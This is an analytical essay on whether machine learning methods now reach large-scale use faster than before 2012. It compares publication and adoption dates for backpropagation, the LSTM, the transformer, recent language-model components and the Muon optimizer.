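# Has the time from publication to large-scale use of machine learning methods shrunk since 2012?

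## The claim that machine learning methods now reach large-scale use faster

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programmers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The field advances partly through new methods, such as a better training procedure or a better design for the program. Researchers usually publish a method in a paper and test it on small problems. Large-scale use comes later, sometimes by decades. A method's lag is the time from its publication to its adoption at scale, which means its first documented use either in a training run near the largest of its day or in a product with many millions of users.

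Many people who follow the field believe that the time from a method's publication to its large-scale use has become much shorter since about 2012. They usually cite backpropagation, the LSTM and the transformer as evidence.

### Backpropagation, the LSTM and the transformer

All three concern neural networks. A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. A unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a set of weights, adds the products and sends the result to the layer above. The weights are the network's parameters, and training means searching for weights that make the final output correct.

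Backpropagation is the standard procedure for that search. It takes an example with a known answer, such as a labelled photograph, and measures how far the network's output is from that answer. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, computing how much each connection contributed to the error. Finally, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with the next example. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that units in the middle layers come to represent useful features of the task without anyone specifying them in advance. Simpler procedures of the time could not do this.

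Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a neural network design for sequences such as speech and text. Older recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and feed the result of each step into the next. Backpropagation must carry the error back through every step, and over a long sequence the error signal tends to fade, a problem Hochreiter analysed in 1991. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) added memory cells through which the error passes undiminished, and trained gates that control access to those cells. The new network could link events more than 1,000 steps apart, though only on artificial test data.

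The transformer drops the step-by-step processing of recurrent networks. For each word in a text, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. This operation, called self-attention, connects any two words directly, however far apart they are. It also suits graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* that a recurrent layer needs as many consecutive operations as the sequence has items, while a self-attention layer needs a fixed number. Their larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation by more than two points on BLEU, a standard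 score of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one.

### What scaling up means

Scaling up a method means applying it, largely unchanged, with more parameters, training data and training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Adding parameters or training data increases the compute required, because training performs arithmetic for every parameter on every example.

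The larger transformer of 2017 took about 2.3×10^19 FLOP to train. In mid-2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, more than twenty million times as much. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 to estimate that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that.

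Developers pay for larger training runs because the return is fairly predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a transformer's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it was not trained on, follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, as long as the other two are not limiting performance. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion.

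GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, is the best-known product of this approach. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of an earlier model, its dataset and the length of its training. Transformer language models had already grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training.

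### The usual figures

For backpropagation, the usual end point is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students built in Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published in 2012, describes the network, which had 60 million parameters and was trained on GPUs with more than a million labelled photographs. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, treats this win as the moment when much of the research community began to pay attention. Neural networks had produced some impressive results in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but progress then stalled, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on to other techniques, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

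This section uses two Google products to date the LSTM's large-scale use. *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) reported in September 2015 that the company's new speech models, a type of LSTM, were handling voice searches in the Google app and dictation on Android phones. A year later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a translation system with eight LSTM layers to encode the source sentence and eight to produce the translation. In side-by-side human ratings of simple sentences, the system made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system Google had been running.

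For the transformer, the clock runs from June 2017 to the GPT-3 paper of May 2020.

| Method | Published | Usual end point | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 (training run) | 26 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | Google voice search, 2015, and Google's translation system, 2016 (products) | 18 to 19 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 (training run) | just under 3 years |

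Other dates are defensible for the same methods. For example, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) dates the first LSTM in Android's speech recogniser to May 2012.

### Who makes the claim

The comparison tends to appear in passing, as support for a larger prediction. In *9 months since GPT-3 revolution*, the blogger anhinga-anhinga (2021) called GPT-3 the "AlexNet moment" of the transformer. The blogger wrote that transformers took three years to get to GPT-3, while convolutional networks, the type of image network used in AlexNet, dated from 1989 and took more than 20 years to get to AlexNet. The blogger concluded that "things can really start happening very fast" and that true AI might emerge at any moment.

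MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) is a source for the long earlier lag in this comparison. James Somers wrote there that after the 1986 backpropagation paper it took "another 26 years before increasing computational power made good on the discovery". The article appeared in September 2017, three months after the transformer paper. Somers suspected that deep learning might be nearing the end of its revolution, since its central idea was already three decades old, and he did not argue that lags had shrunk. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, one of the researchers he interviewed, took the story of backpropagation as encouragement for his own unfinished work, which he thought might need another couple of decades.

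### Three proposed explanations

People who accept that lags have shortened offer three main reasons. The first is that older methods needed more compute than was available when they appeared, whereas large training runs were already feasible when the transformer arrived. The second is the rise of industry laboratories, where the people who invent a method work for a company with the money, hardware and products to use it at once. The third is that the research community has grown and now shares papers and code so quickly that people adopt good methods sooner.

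These reasons can all be true, and they overlap in practice. The transformer's inventors, for example, worked at Google, had modern GPUs and published to a large audience.

### Why the cause matters

Whether more researchers would have shortened the lag between backpropagation's publication in 1986 and its large-scale use around 2012 depends on what caused the lag. If no earlier computer could train a large enough network on enough data, a research community twice as large might have discovered the method some years before 1986, but large-scale use would still have begun around 2012. The extra researchers would mainly have lengthened the lag. If the delay arose instead because too few people tried the method, improved it or shared working code, more researchers would have brought large-scale use forward, perhaps by many years.

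The same reasoning applies to research done by AI systems, which could quickly add a great deal of research labour without adding computer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which AI systems find better algorithms, which then make AI systems more capable. In the model, capabilities also depend on training compute, and a shortage of compute can weaken the loop. The paper also notes that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

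One reason for that dependence may be that some methods give a larger advantage at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute an old method would need to match a new one. The transformer's gain over the LSTM rose with training compute. If automated researchers had produced the transformer in 1997, most of its advantage would have been unavailable until somebody could pay for large enough training runs.

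Inventing a method may take much less compute than benefiting from it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that researchers could have developed half of them even if limited to eight H100 GPUs, a chip then common in AI data centres. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the disputed question of how far research labour can substitute for compute in the search for new methods. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the compute needed for experiments to limit progress even if AI supplied abundant labour. Yet they thought that such labour could get considerably more out of each experiment, and that overall progress might be between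 2 and 20 times faster.

### The order of the argument

The first step is to establish whether lags have shortened, before asking why. This starts with the dates, because moving either end of an interval by a few years can change a comparison among three methods. The next step is to measure the lag for each method in a broader sample that includes more than famous successes. The sample must then be adjusted for methods still waiting. A long wait that began in 2018 has not ended yet, so it is missing from any list of completed lags, which makes recent methods look faster than they are. Methods that spread slowly even after 2012 provide a further check. The three explanations follow, in the order of computing power, industry laboratories and the research community. What past lags imply for research done by AI systems comes last, because it depends on those results.

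## Choosing the publication date and the adoption date

A method's publication and adoption dates can each be chosen in several defensible ways, and the choice changes the lag between them. The transformer's lag is 16 months if it ends with BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, and 65 months if it ends with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For backpropagation, the lag is eight months with one pair of dates and 52 years with another. Comparing methods therefore requires choosing both dates by the same rules for every method.

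### When the wait begins

The clock could start with the first appearance of an idea, with the first paper that shows the method working, or with the first version in the form that people later used at scale. The effect of this choice is easiest to see with the end date held fixed, for example at an early mass-market product:

- For backpropagation, neural-network speech recognition in the Jelly Bean release of Android, which Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, described in August 2012.
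- For the LSTM, voicemail transcription in Google Voice, which Danko (2015), in *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice*, announced in July 2015.
- For the transformer, the search engine Bing, which began using large transformers in April 2019, according to Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs*.

The idea behind backpropagation is much older than the 1986 paper. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a historical survey, traces it to work on control systems in the early 1960s. Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis set out the efficient version without mentioning neural networks, and Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1981. Researchers still dispute who deserves the credit. The lag to 2012 is 52 years if counted from 1960, 42 from 1970, 31 from 1981 and 26 from 1986.

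The LSTM is hard to date because its design kept changing after publication. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, date its inception to 1995, two years before the journal paper. The 1997 network lacked the forget gate, which lets the network clear its memory. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) credits the forget gate to a 2000 paper and the version that became standard to a 2005 paper.

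These changes were substantive. Greff and colleagues ran 5,400 experiments on speech, handwriting and music, comparing the standard LSTM with eight variants that each differed in one respect. They found that the forget gate was one of the two most critical components. One could fairly argue that the LSTM Google adopted in 2015 dated from 2005, which would make the delay ten years instead of the usual count of 18.

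The transformer's time to adoption also depends on which publication we count from. Bing adopted it 22 months after the transformer paper and six months after BERT, the version Bing used. Attention, the transformer's central operation, had already appeared in a recurrent translation network called RNNsearch, which Epoch AI's list of notable models dates to September 2014, 55 months before Bing's adoption.

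Under each of these rules for choosing the start date, the LSTM took more than four times as long as the transformer to reach large-scale use. The gap becomes misleading only when methods are dated by different rules, for example if backpropagation is counted from its earliest precursor and the transformer from its latest revision.

The first paper that shows the method working is the best of the three starting points. Starting from the idea counts the time spent inventing the method as part of the time taken to adopt it. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and counts deployment separately. Starting from the final form leaves out some of the delay that should be measured, because users are often waiting for the method to improve. It also lets the analyst decide which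 revision was the important one.

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, used a similar start rule to trace the innovations behind large language models. They dated each innovation from the earliest publication that introduced it, including preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Including preprints matters because a journal or conference version can appear many months after the paper has been widely read.

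### When the wait ends

Using the first commercial product as the adoption date gives the shortest lag. Researchers trained convolutional image networks with backpropagation from 1989, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* notes that companies were using them commercially in the 1990s. The best-known example was an AT&T system that read the amounts on bank cheques. Several US banks had it in service from June 1996, and it read millions of cheques a day. With that as the adoption date, backpropagation's lag falls from 26 years to just under ten.

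It is debatable whether the cheque reader counts as large-scale use. It read an enormous number of cheques, but its users were banks and its task was narrow. If large-scale use requires a product with many millions of users, the adoption date moves to 2012, with Android's speech recogniser.

The LSTM's lag is almost 18 years if measured to the July 2015 announcement. *On Learning to Think* (2015) put the number of smartphone users with access to Google's LSTM speech recognition at over a billion, so the scale is clear. The date is less certain, because Beaufays gave May 2012, which would make the lag 14 and a half years. Sak and colleagues associated 2012 with an earlier kind of deep network, but they also wrote that LSTMs had improved the recogniser before the new models they announced in September 2015. The first use therefore probably fell between May 2012 and July 2015.

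Bing is the earliest clear case of large-scale transformer use. Google followed in October 2019, when it began applying BERT to its search engine. Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*, dates the announcement to 25 October. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten US searches in English (*Understanding searches better than ever before*). ChatGPT was the first transformer product that many people knowingly used, but search engines had been using transformers for more than three years when it came out.

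A lag that ends with a product launch, unlike one that ends with a training run, also includes the time needed to make a method efficient enough to use at scale. A cut-down BERT with three layers took 77 milliseconds per calculation on 20 processor cores, and Microsoft estimated that it would need tens of thousands of servers to ship a single search improvement that way. Its engineers rewrote the model for GPUs and raised the number of calculations per second about 800-fold. Bing could then run more than a million calculations per second on about 2,000 virtual machines.

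Contest wins and landmark models come earlier than products. In 2009, LSTM networks won three handwriting-recognition competitions, in French, Arabic and Farsi. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, these were the first official international pattern-recognition contests won by a recurrent network. LSTM was outperforming competing methods on difficult real data about six years before the Google Voice announcement. A contest win shows that a method is good, but it is weak evidence of how widely people use it.

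### Training runs near the largest of their day

If we date adoption by a very large training run, backpropagation had almost no lag. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the 1986 backpropagation network at 6.7×10^8 FLOP, close to the largest earlier figure in its list, 7.2×10^8 FLOP for a 1960 perceptron (a simple early neural network). NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text by backpropagation, followed eight months later with more than 40 times as much compute.

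The 1997 LSTM paper also included a record run of 3.2×10^13 FLOP. LSTMs then fell far behind, and a 2012 LSTM language model used about 1/80 as much compute as the largest earlier run in the list. The next LSTM known to be near the top is a translation network that Google published in September 2014. It used 5.6×10^19 FLOP, almost five times the previous record, and came nearly 17 years after the LSTM paper.

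The transformer is the only one of the three whose first training run was far smaller than the largest of its time. In June 2017, the largest known run was Google's 2016 LSTM translation system, which used 6.6×10^21 FLOP. The original transformer used several hundred times less, by both Epoch AI's figure and the higher one from Vaswani and colleagues. In October 2018, BERT was still about 30 times below the record. GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, came within a factor of five in February 2019, and RoBERTa, Facebook's larger version of BERT, almost equalled the record that July. In May 2020, GPT-3 used much more compute than any earlier run.

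Many early models in the list have no compute estimate, so these figures may leave out a large run. The records of the 1980s were also tiny in absolute terms, so being near the largest run of 1986 meant matching a handful of small experiments. AlexNet used about 700 million times as much compute as the 1986 network.

### Default use and peak use

Two later end points describe how far a method spread. One is the date when it became the default choice for new models. In March 2015, Greff and colleagues described LSTMs as the state of the art for a variety of problems. In Epoch AI's list, every language model with more than 10^22 FLOP from September 2019 to mid-2021 was a transformer. Backpropagation is harder to date. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* calls it the central learning algorithm for neural networks as of 2014, but it had held that position among neural-network researchers long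 before neural networks became popular again.

The other end point is peak use, which nobody can date until a method has declined. Of the three methods, only the LSTM has clearly declined. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reported that Google Translate began using an LSTM for all Chinese-to-English translation in September 2016. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) reported that Google had replaced that system by June 2020.

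The replacement used a transformer to encode the source sentence but kept a recurrent network to produce the translation, because the recurrent part ran much faster and the transformer version was not significantly better. Google's own translation product was using only part of the transformer three years after Google's researchers had introduced it as a translation system. An analyst would have to decide whether that counts as adoption.

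The table applies each end rule to the three methods. The start dates come from Epoch AI's list. Most lags of more than three years are rounded to whole years, and the transformer's lags are given in months.

| Method and start | Landmark result | Products | Training run near the largest | Default choice | Peak use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, October 1986 | AlexNet, September 2012, per Epoch AI: 26 years | Cheque readers, June 1996, with commercial use in the 1990s per *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*: 10 years. Android speech, August 2012, per Vanhoucke: 26 years | NETtalk, June 1987, per Epoch AI: 8 months | By 2014, per *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*: at most 28 years | Not yet reached |
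| LSTM, November 1997 | Handwriting contests, 2009, per *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*: 12 years | Google Voice, July 2015, per Danko: 18 years | Google's translation network, September 2014, per Epoch AI: 17 years | By March 2015, per Greff and colleagues: 17 years | Probably 2016 to 2020, per Le and Schuster and Caswell and Liang: 19 to 23 years |
| Transformer, June 2017 | BERT, October 2018, per Epoch AI: 16 months | Bing, April 2019, per Microsoft: 22 months. Google Search, October 2019, per Abril: 28 months. ChatGPT, November 2022, date of OpenAI's launch: 65 months | GPT-2, February 2019, per Epoch AI: 20 months. GPT-3, May 2020, per Epoch AI: 35 months | Large language models from September 2019, per Epoch AI: 27 months | Not yet reached |

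The LSTM's lag is far longer than the transformer's in every column that has both. Backpropagation supports the claim of shrinking lags in only some columns. Its lag is a decade or more when adoption is dated by products or landmark results, but shorter than the transformer's when adoption is dated by frontier training runs.

### Late publication and zero lags

Publication dates can mislead because a laboratory may use a method before publishing it, perhaps to keep it from competitors. Suppose a company trains a large model with a new method in 2023 and publishes the method in 2024, and a rival adopts it in 2025. The lag from publication to use is minus one year for the company and plus one year for the rival. Neither figure includes the time the company spent developing the method in private.

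Companies can also be late to disclose that they use a method, which makes lags look too long. Bing had been running transformers since April 2019, but Microsoft didn't disclose this until November, according to its news page. Dating adoption from the announcement would give a lag of 29 months instead of 22.

The second problem arises when a method first appears in the report on the large model that uses it. A transformer generating text normally stores the keys and values of all the earlier words, which takes a lot of memory. Multi-head latent attention, for example, compresses them into a smaller set of numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024 in the report on its model DeepSeek-V2. Publication and first use in a large model therefore have the same date, and the measured lag is zero however long the method took to develop.

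The lag for Google's LSTM translation system depends on what counts as the method. Le and Schuster announced the paper and the product on the same day, when the system was already handling about 18 million translations a day. The lag is zero if the method is the system itself, two years if it is attention, counted from RNNsearch, and almost 19 years if it is the LSTM, counted from the original paper.

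Methods that first appear inside a large model have a lag of zero, which can create a false trend. If such methods become more common, the average lag will fall even if methods spread between developers no faster than before. But excluding them would discard real cases in which a company moved very quickly from an experiment to a large model. It is better to mark these methods, report how many there are, and measure the time until a second large model uses each one.

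### A default rule

From here on, "lag" means the time from the earliest public paper that shows a method working, preprints included, to the method's first documented use in a large training run other than the one that introduced it. A run is large if it is within a factor of ten of the biggest run known at the time. Where a lag ends with a product or some other event instead, we name that event.

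This rule suits a comparison of many methods because papers and training runs leave dated public records. It also resembles Cottier and colleagues' check of which innovations appeared in the ten largest documented language models. If a data set covers only a fixed group of large models, as theirs does, a model's inclusion in that group has to replace the factor-of-ten criterion.

The factor is arbitrary, but the LSTM's lag is much longer than the transformer's whatever factor is used. If a run could be 100 times smaller than the record, the transformer's lag would be 14 months, ending with a translation model from August 2018, and the LSTM's would be about 15 years. If a run had to come within a few per cent of the record, the transformer's lag would be 25 months and the LSTM's 17 years.

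A fixed minimum for large-scale use, such as 10^17 FLOP, would postpone the adoption date of every older method until computers were fast enough to reach it. No run in Epoch AI's list reached that level before 2007, so backpropagation would again show a long delay by definition. The data could then no longer be used to test whether computing power was the real cause of the delay.

Under a relative standard, a method can count as adopted long before it matters much in practice. Backpropagation's lag is eight months by this standard, yet *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* describes the years around 2000 as a time when other techniques dominated many practical and commercial uses of pattern recognition. For methods published before 2012, the date of the first mass-market product is also worth giving.

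The rule also misses methods that succeed in products without a large training run, as the cheque readers did. It records only the first large use, so a method that one developer tried and dropped counts the same as one that everybody adopted. Finally, it depends on developers describing their models. Cottier and colleagues could count an innovation only if the model's paper gave evidence of it, and a developer that publishes no such details can use a method for years without the rule recording it.

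## Collecting a sample of methods and measuring their lags

Even if everybody agreed on the dates for backpropagation, the LSTM and the transformer, three methods would be too few to establish a trend. Three lags can come in six possible orders, one of which is a steady decline, so if lags had no trend, three methods drawn at random would still show a steady decline one time in six. These three are also not a random sample, because backpropagation and the LSTM are famous partly for how long they took to come into wide use, and the transformer partly for how fast it spread. Researchers published thousands of other methods over the same decades, and somebody could surely find three whose lags grew.

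A better sample needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which methods to include. One option is to list well-known breakthroughs and look up how old the methods behind them were. Another is to list the components of a recent model and look up when each first appeared.

### Looking back from breakthroughs

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross started with six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous three decades. For each, he gave the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time of the breakthrough.

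| Breakthrough, as he described it | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
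| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sites | 1 |
| 2014: Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet's labelled photographs | 4 |
| 2015: Google DeepMind matches human players at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of more than 50 Atari games | 2 |

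The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets less than three.

Contrary to the popular claim, the algorithm lags mostly rise with the date of the breakthrough, by about 0.6 years per calendar year in a straight-line fit to the six points. This doesn't show that lags were lengthening. Subtracting each lag from its breakthrough date puts all six algorithms between 1983 and 1992, while the breakthroughs run from 1994 to 2015. When all the methods come from about the same decade, later breakthroughs will generally have longer lags. The sample has no algorithm from after 1992, so it can't be used to compare old methods with new ones.

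Wissner-Gross also counted from very early dates. By his own description, five of the six systems used a variant of the algorithm he dated. Google DeepMind's program, for example, used a variant of Q-learning, and counting from that variant would give a much shorter lag than 23 years. The same problem arises in deciding whether Google's LSTM dates from 1997 or 2005.

He suggested that this pattern arises because the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused in the literature until somebody assembles a large, high-quality dataset, after which engineers adapt them to the hardware of the day. If so, building datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold compared with work on algorithms alone. He thought that existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to write long creative works or take standardised exams, given the right training data. Machines now do both,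 but they use the transformer, which did not exist when he wrote, and far more compute.

The short dataset lags support this idea less strongly than they seem to. Google gathered its text in the same year as its translation breakthrough, and IBM's document collection was updated the year before Watson's win, but assembling fresh data may simply have been part of each project. The computers were probably only a few years old too, so one could use the same comparison to argue that hardware was the constraint. Data is still a possible cause, alongside computing power, industry laboratories and the research community.

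### Taking a current model apart

Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations, which he compiled to estimate how much compute their development took, also gives each one's publication date. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were the most capable open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. Both build on earlier models, so he worked through three generations of Meta's Llama, plus DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3. He included methods the developers had used, however often other researchers cited them, and methods that had only inspired a modification, if the developers cited them. He left out everything after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

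This rule removes much of the hindsight from the selection. A method qualifies because it is part of the model, whether or not its history makes a good story. A quarter of the catalogue consists of schemes for spreading a training run over many GPUs, which a list of famous breakthroughs would leave out.

The rule also leaves out methods that everybody takes for granted, because developers rarely cite them. Both models learn by backpropagation, but the catalogue doesn't include it, or anything else from before 2014, so it probably misses some of the longest lags. Developers also tend to cite their own organisation's work. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek.

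Turning Barnett's dates into lags requires knowing which large model used each method first. The requirement that a model be within a factor of ten of the biggest run is hard to apply here, because the companies with the biggest recent runs publish few details of their methods. In the next table, "large model" therefore means a language model with at least 50 billion parameters whose developer has described its design. The table covers 12 components from Barnett's catalogue for which the first such model is reasonably clear. The publication months are from his catalogue, and the adoption months are when the models came out.

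Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them.

| Component | What it does | Published | First large model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | Gives groups of GPU threads separate jobs, such as moving data or calculating | February 2014 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 130 |
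| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale, with less arithmetic than the older method | October 2019 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2021 | 26 |
| SwiGLU | Lets one part of a layer control how much of another part passes through | February 2020 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes word order by rotating the queries and keys | February 2021 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 14 |
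| Memory-efficient attention | Computes attention in pieces, without storing every score at once | December 2021 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 14 |
| FlashAttention | Gives the same result as ordinary attention with less traffic to and from GPU memory | May 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several heads share keys and values, which saves memory | May 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 |
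| Context parallelism | Splits one long text across many GPUs | October 2023 | Meta's Llama 3, July 2024 | 9 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Uses many small experts, plus some that process every token | January 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 4 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several coming tokens at each step | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Stores keys and values in compressed form | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 |
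| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing | Keeps all experts busy without adding a penalty to the training objective | August 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 4 |

The median lag is nine months, and the range is zero to 130 months. Multi-head latent attention has a lag of zero because it first appeared in a large model. Counting to DeepSeek-V3, the next large DeepSeek model that used it, would give seven months and leave the median at nine. Newer methods in the table have shorter lags, but they would even if adoption had not sped up, because the list was built backwards from two 2024 models. A method published in 2023 could not have had a five-year lag by then.

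The longest lag, 130 months for warp specialization, is the most doubtful. The 2014 paper on warp specialization applied it to simulations of combustion chemistry, so for part of that time the method was used in a different field. Leaving this lag out doesn't change the median.

Other choices matter more. DeepSeek invented three of the 12 components and put each into one of its own large models within four months. Without those three, the median rises to 14 months. A stricter size requirement would also lengthen some lags. Llama 2 was well below the largest models of 2023, and if only Llama 3 counted, the lag for grouped-query attention would be 14 months instead of two. A few dates are also disputable. Barnett dates rotary position embedding to February 2021, but the preprint appeared in April, which would make its lag 12 months. He lists DeepSeek's modified version of multi-token prediction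 separately and dates it to the DeepSeek-V3 report, which makes its lag zero.

Nearly all of these are drop-in components, which replace one part of an existing model or training program and leave the rest unchanged. A developer can try a new normalisation step in a small model within days and go back to the old one if it doesn't help. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer, however, meant changing the whole design. The nine-month median is therefore weak evidence of how fast another such change in architecture would spread.

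For the same reason, the difference between Wissner-Gross's 18 years and Barnett's nine months doesn't show that lags have fallen sharply. Wissner-Gross dated broad families of methods, such as convolutional networks, while Barnett dated specific techniques, and lags get shorter as methods are defined more narrowly.

Barnett's dates also show how old the parts of a current model are. This age differs from the wait before first use, because a component that enters large models quickly can stay in them for a long time. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, the median age of its 17 catalogued innovations was 28 months. The transformer was seven and a half years old, and byte-pair encoding, the technique that breaks its text into tokens, was more than nine.

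### The Muon optimizer

Muon came out too late for Barnett's catalogue, but its path from a small experiment to a very large model is unusually well documented. It is an optimizer, the part of a training program that calculates how to change the weights after backpropagation has measured their contribution to the error. The standard optimizers for large language models had been Adam and its 2017 variant AdamW, which adjust the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once.

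At each training step, backpropagation produces a matrix of suggested changes to the weights, called the gradient. Muon adds it to 0.95 times the running total from earlier steps. The new total, M, can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the numbers in Σ give the strength of M along each of several independent directions. In practice, a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength, and then moves the weights by a small multiple of the result. According to a post on Muon by PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine learning library, this amplifies rare but important changes that the dominant ones would otherwise outweigh.

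Computing U and V exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon scales M down to a matrix X and then replaces X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times. Each replacement leaves the directions unchanged and turns each strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. With a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, five rounds bring most strengths close enough to one for practical use.

The optimizer Muon emerged from the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a standard set of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. The record list in *modded nanogpt* starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. Better settings and rotary position embedding cut the time to 31.4 minutes in June. On 4 October, Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon and reached 24.9 minutes, and a week later improvements to Muon cut that to 22.3. The blogger varunneal puts the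 record at about 2.2 minutes.

The contest may have helped Muon win trust. Jordan has said of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." Researchers have claimed that many optimizers beat AdamW, but most were never widely used, often because the comparison used a badly tuned AdamW. In a speed contest, a new optimizer has to beat the current record, and anyone who could do equally well with AdamW could take the record by switching back.

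*Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* supports part of this view. Its experiments tuned every optimizer carefully, and the gains over AdamW were smaller than the optimizers' inventors had claimed. Muon and similar matrix-based methods still needed fewer steps, with a speed-up of 30 to 40% per step. According to the paper, short tests can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as training goes on.

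That was the main uncertainty about Muon at the end of 2024. Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, addressed it in February 2025 in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more data. The weights kept growing until they exceeded the range that the GPUs' number format could represent precisely. The researchers fixed this with weight decay, a standard feature of AdamW that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both the original version and AdamW.

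They also corrected the size of Muon's updates. In the original version, the typical change to a weight was 1/√n, where n is the larger dimension of its matrix, so large matrices changed too little and small ones too much. Multiplying each update by 0.2√n made the changes similar in size to AdamW's, which let developers switch to Muon and keep their AdamW settings.

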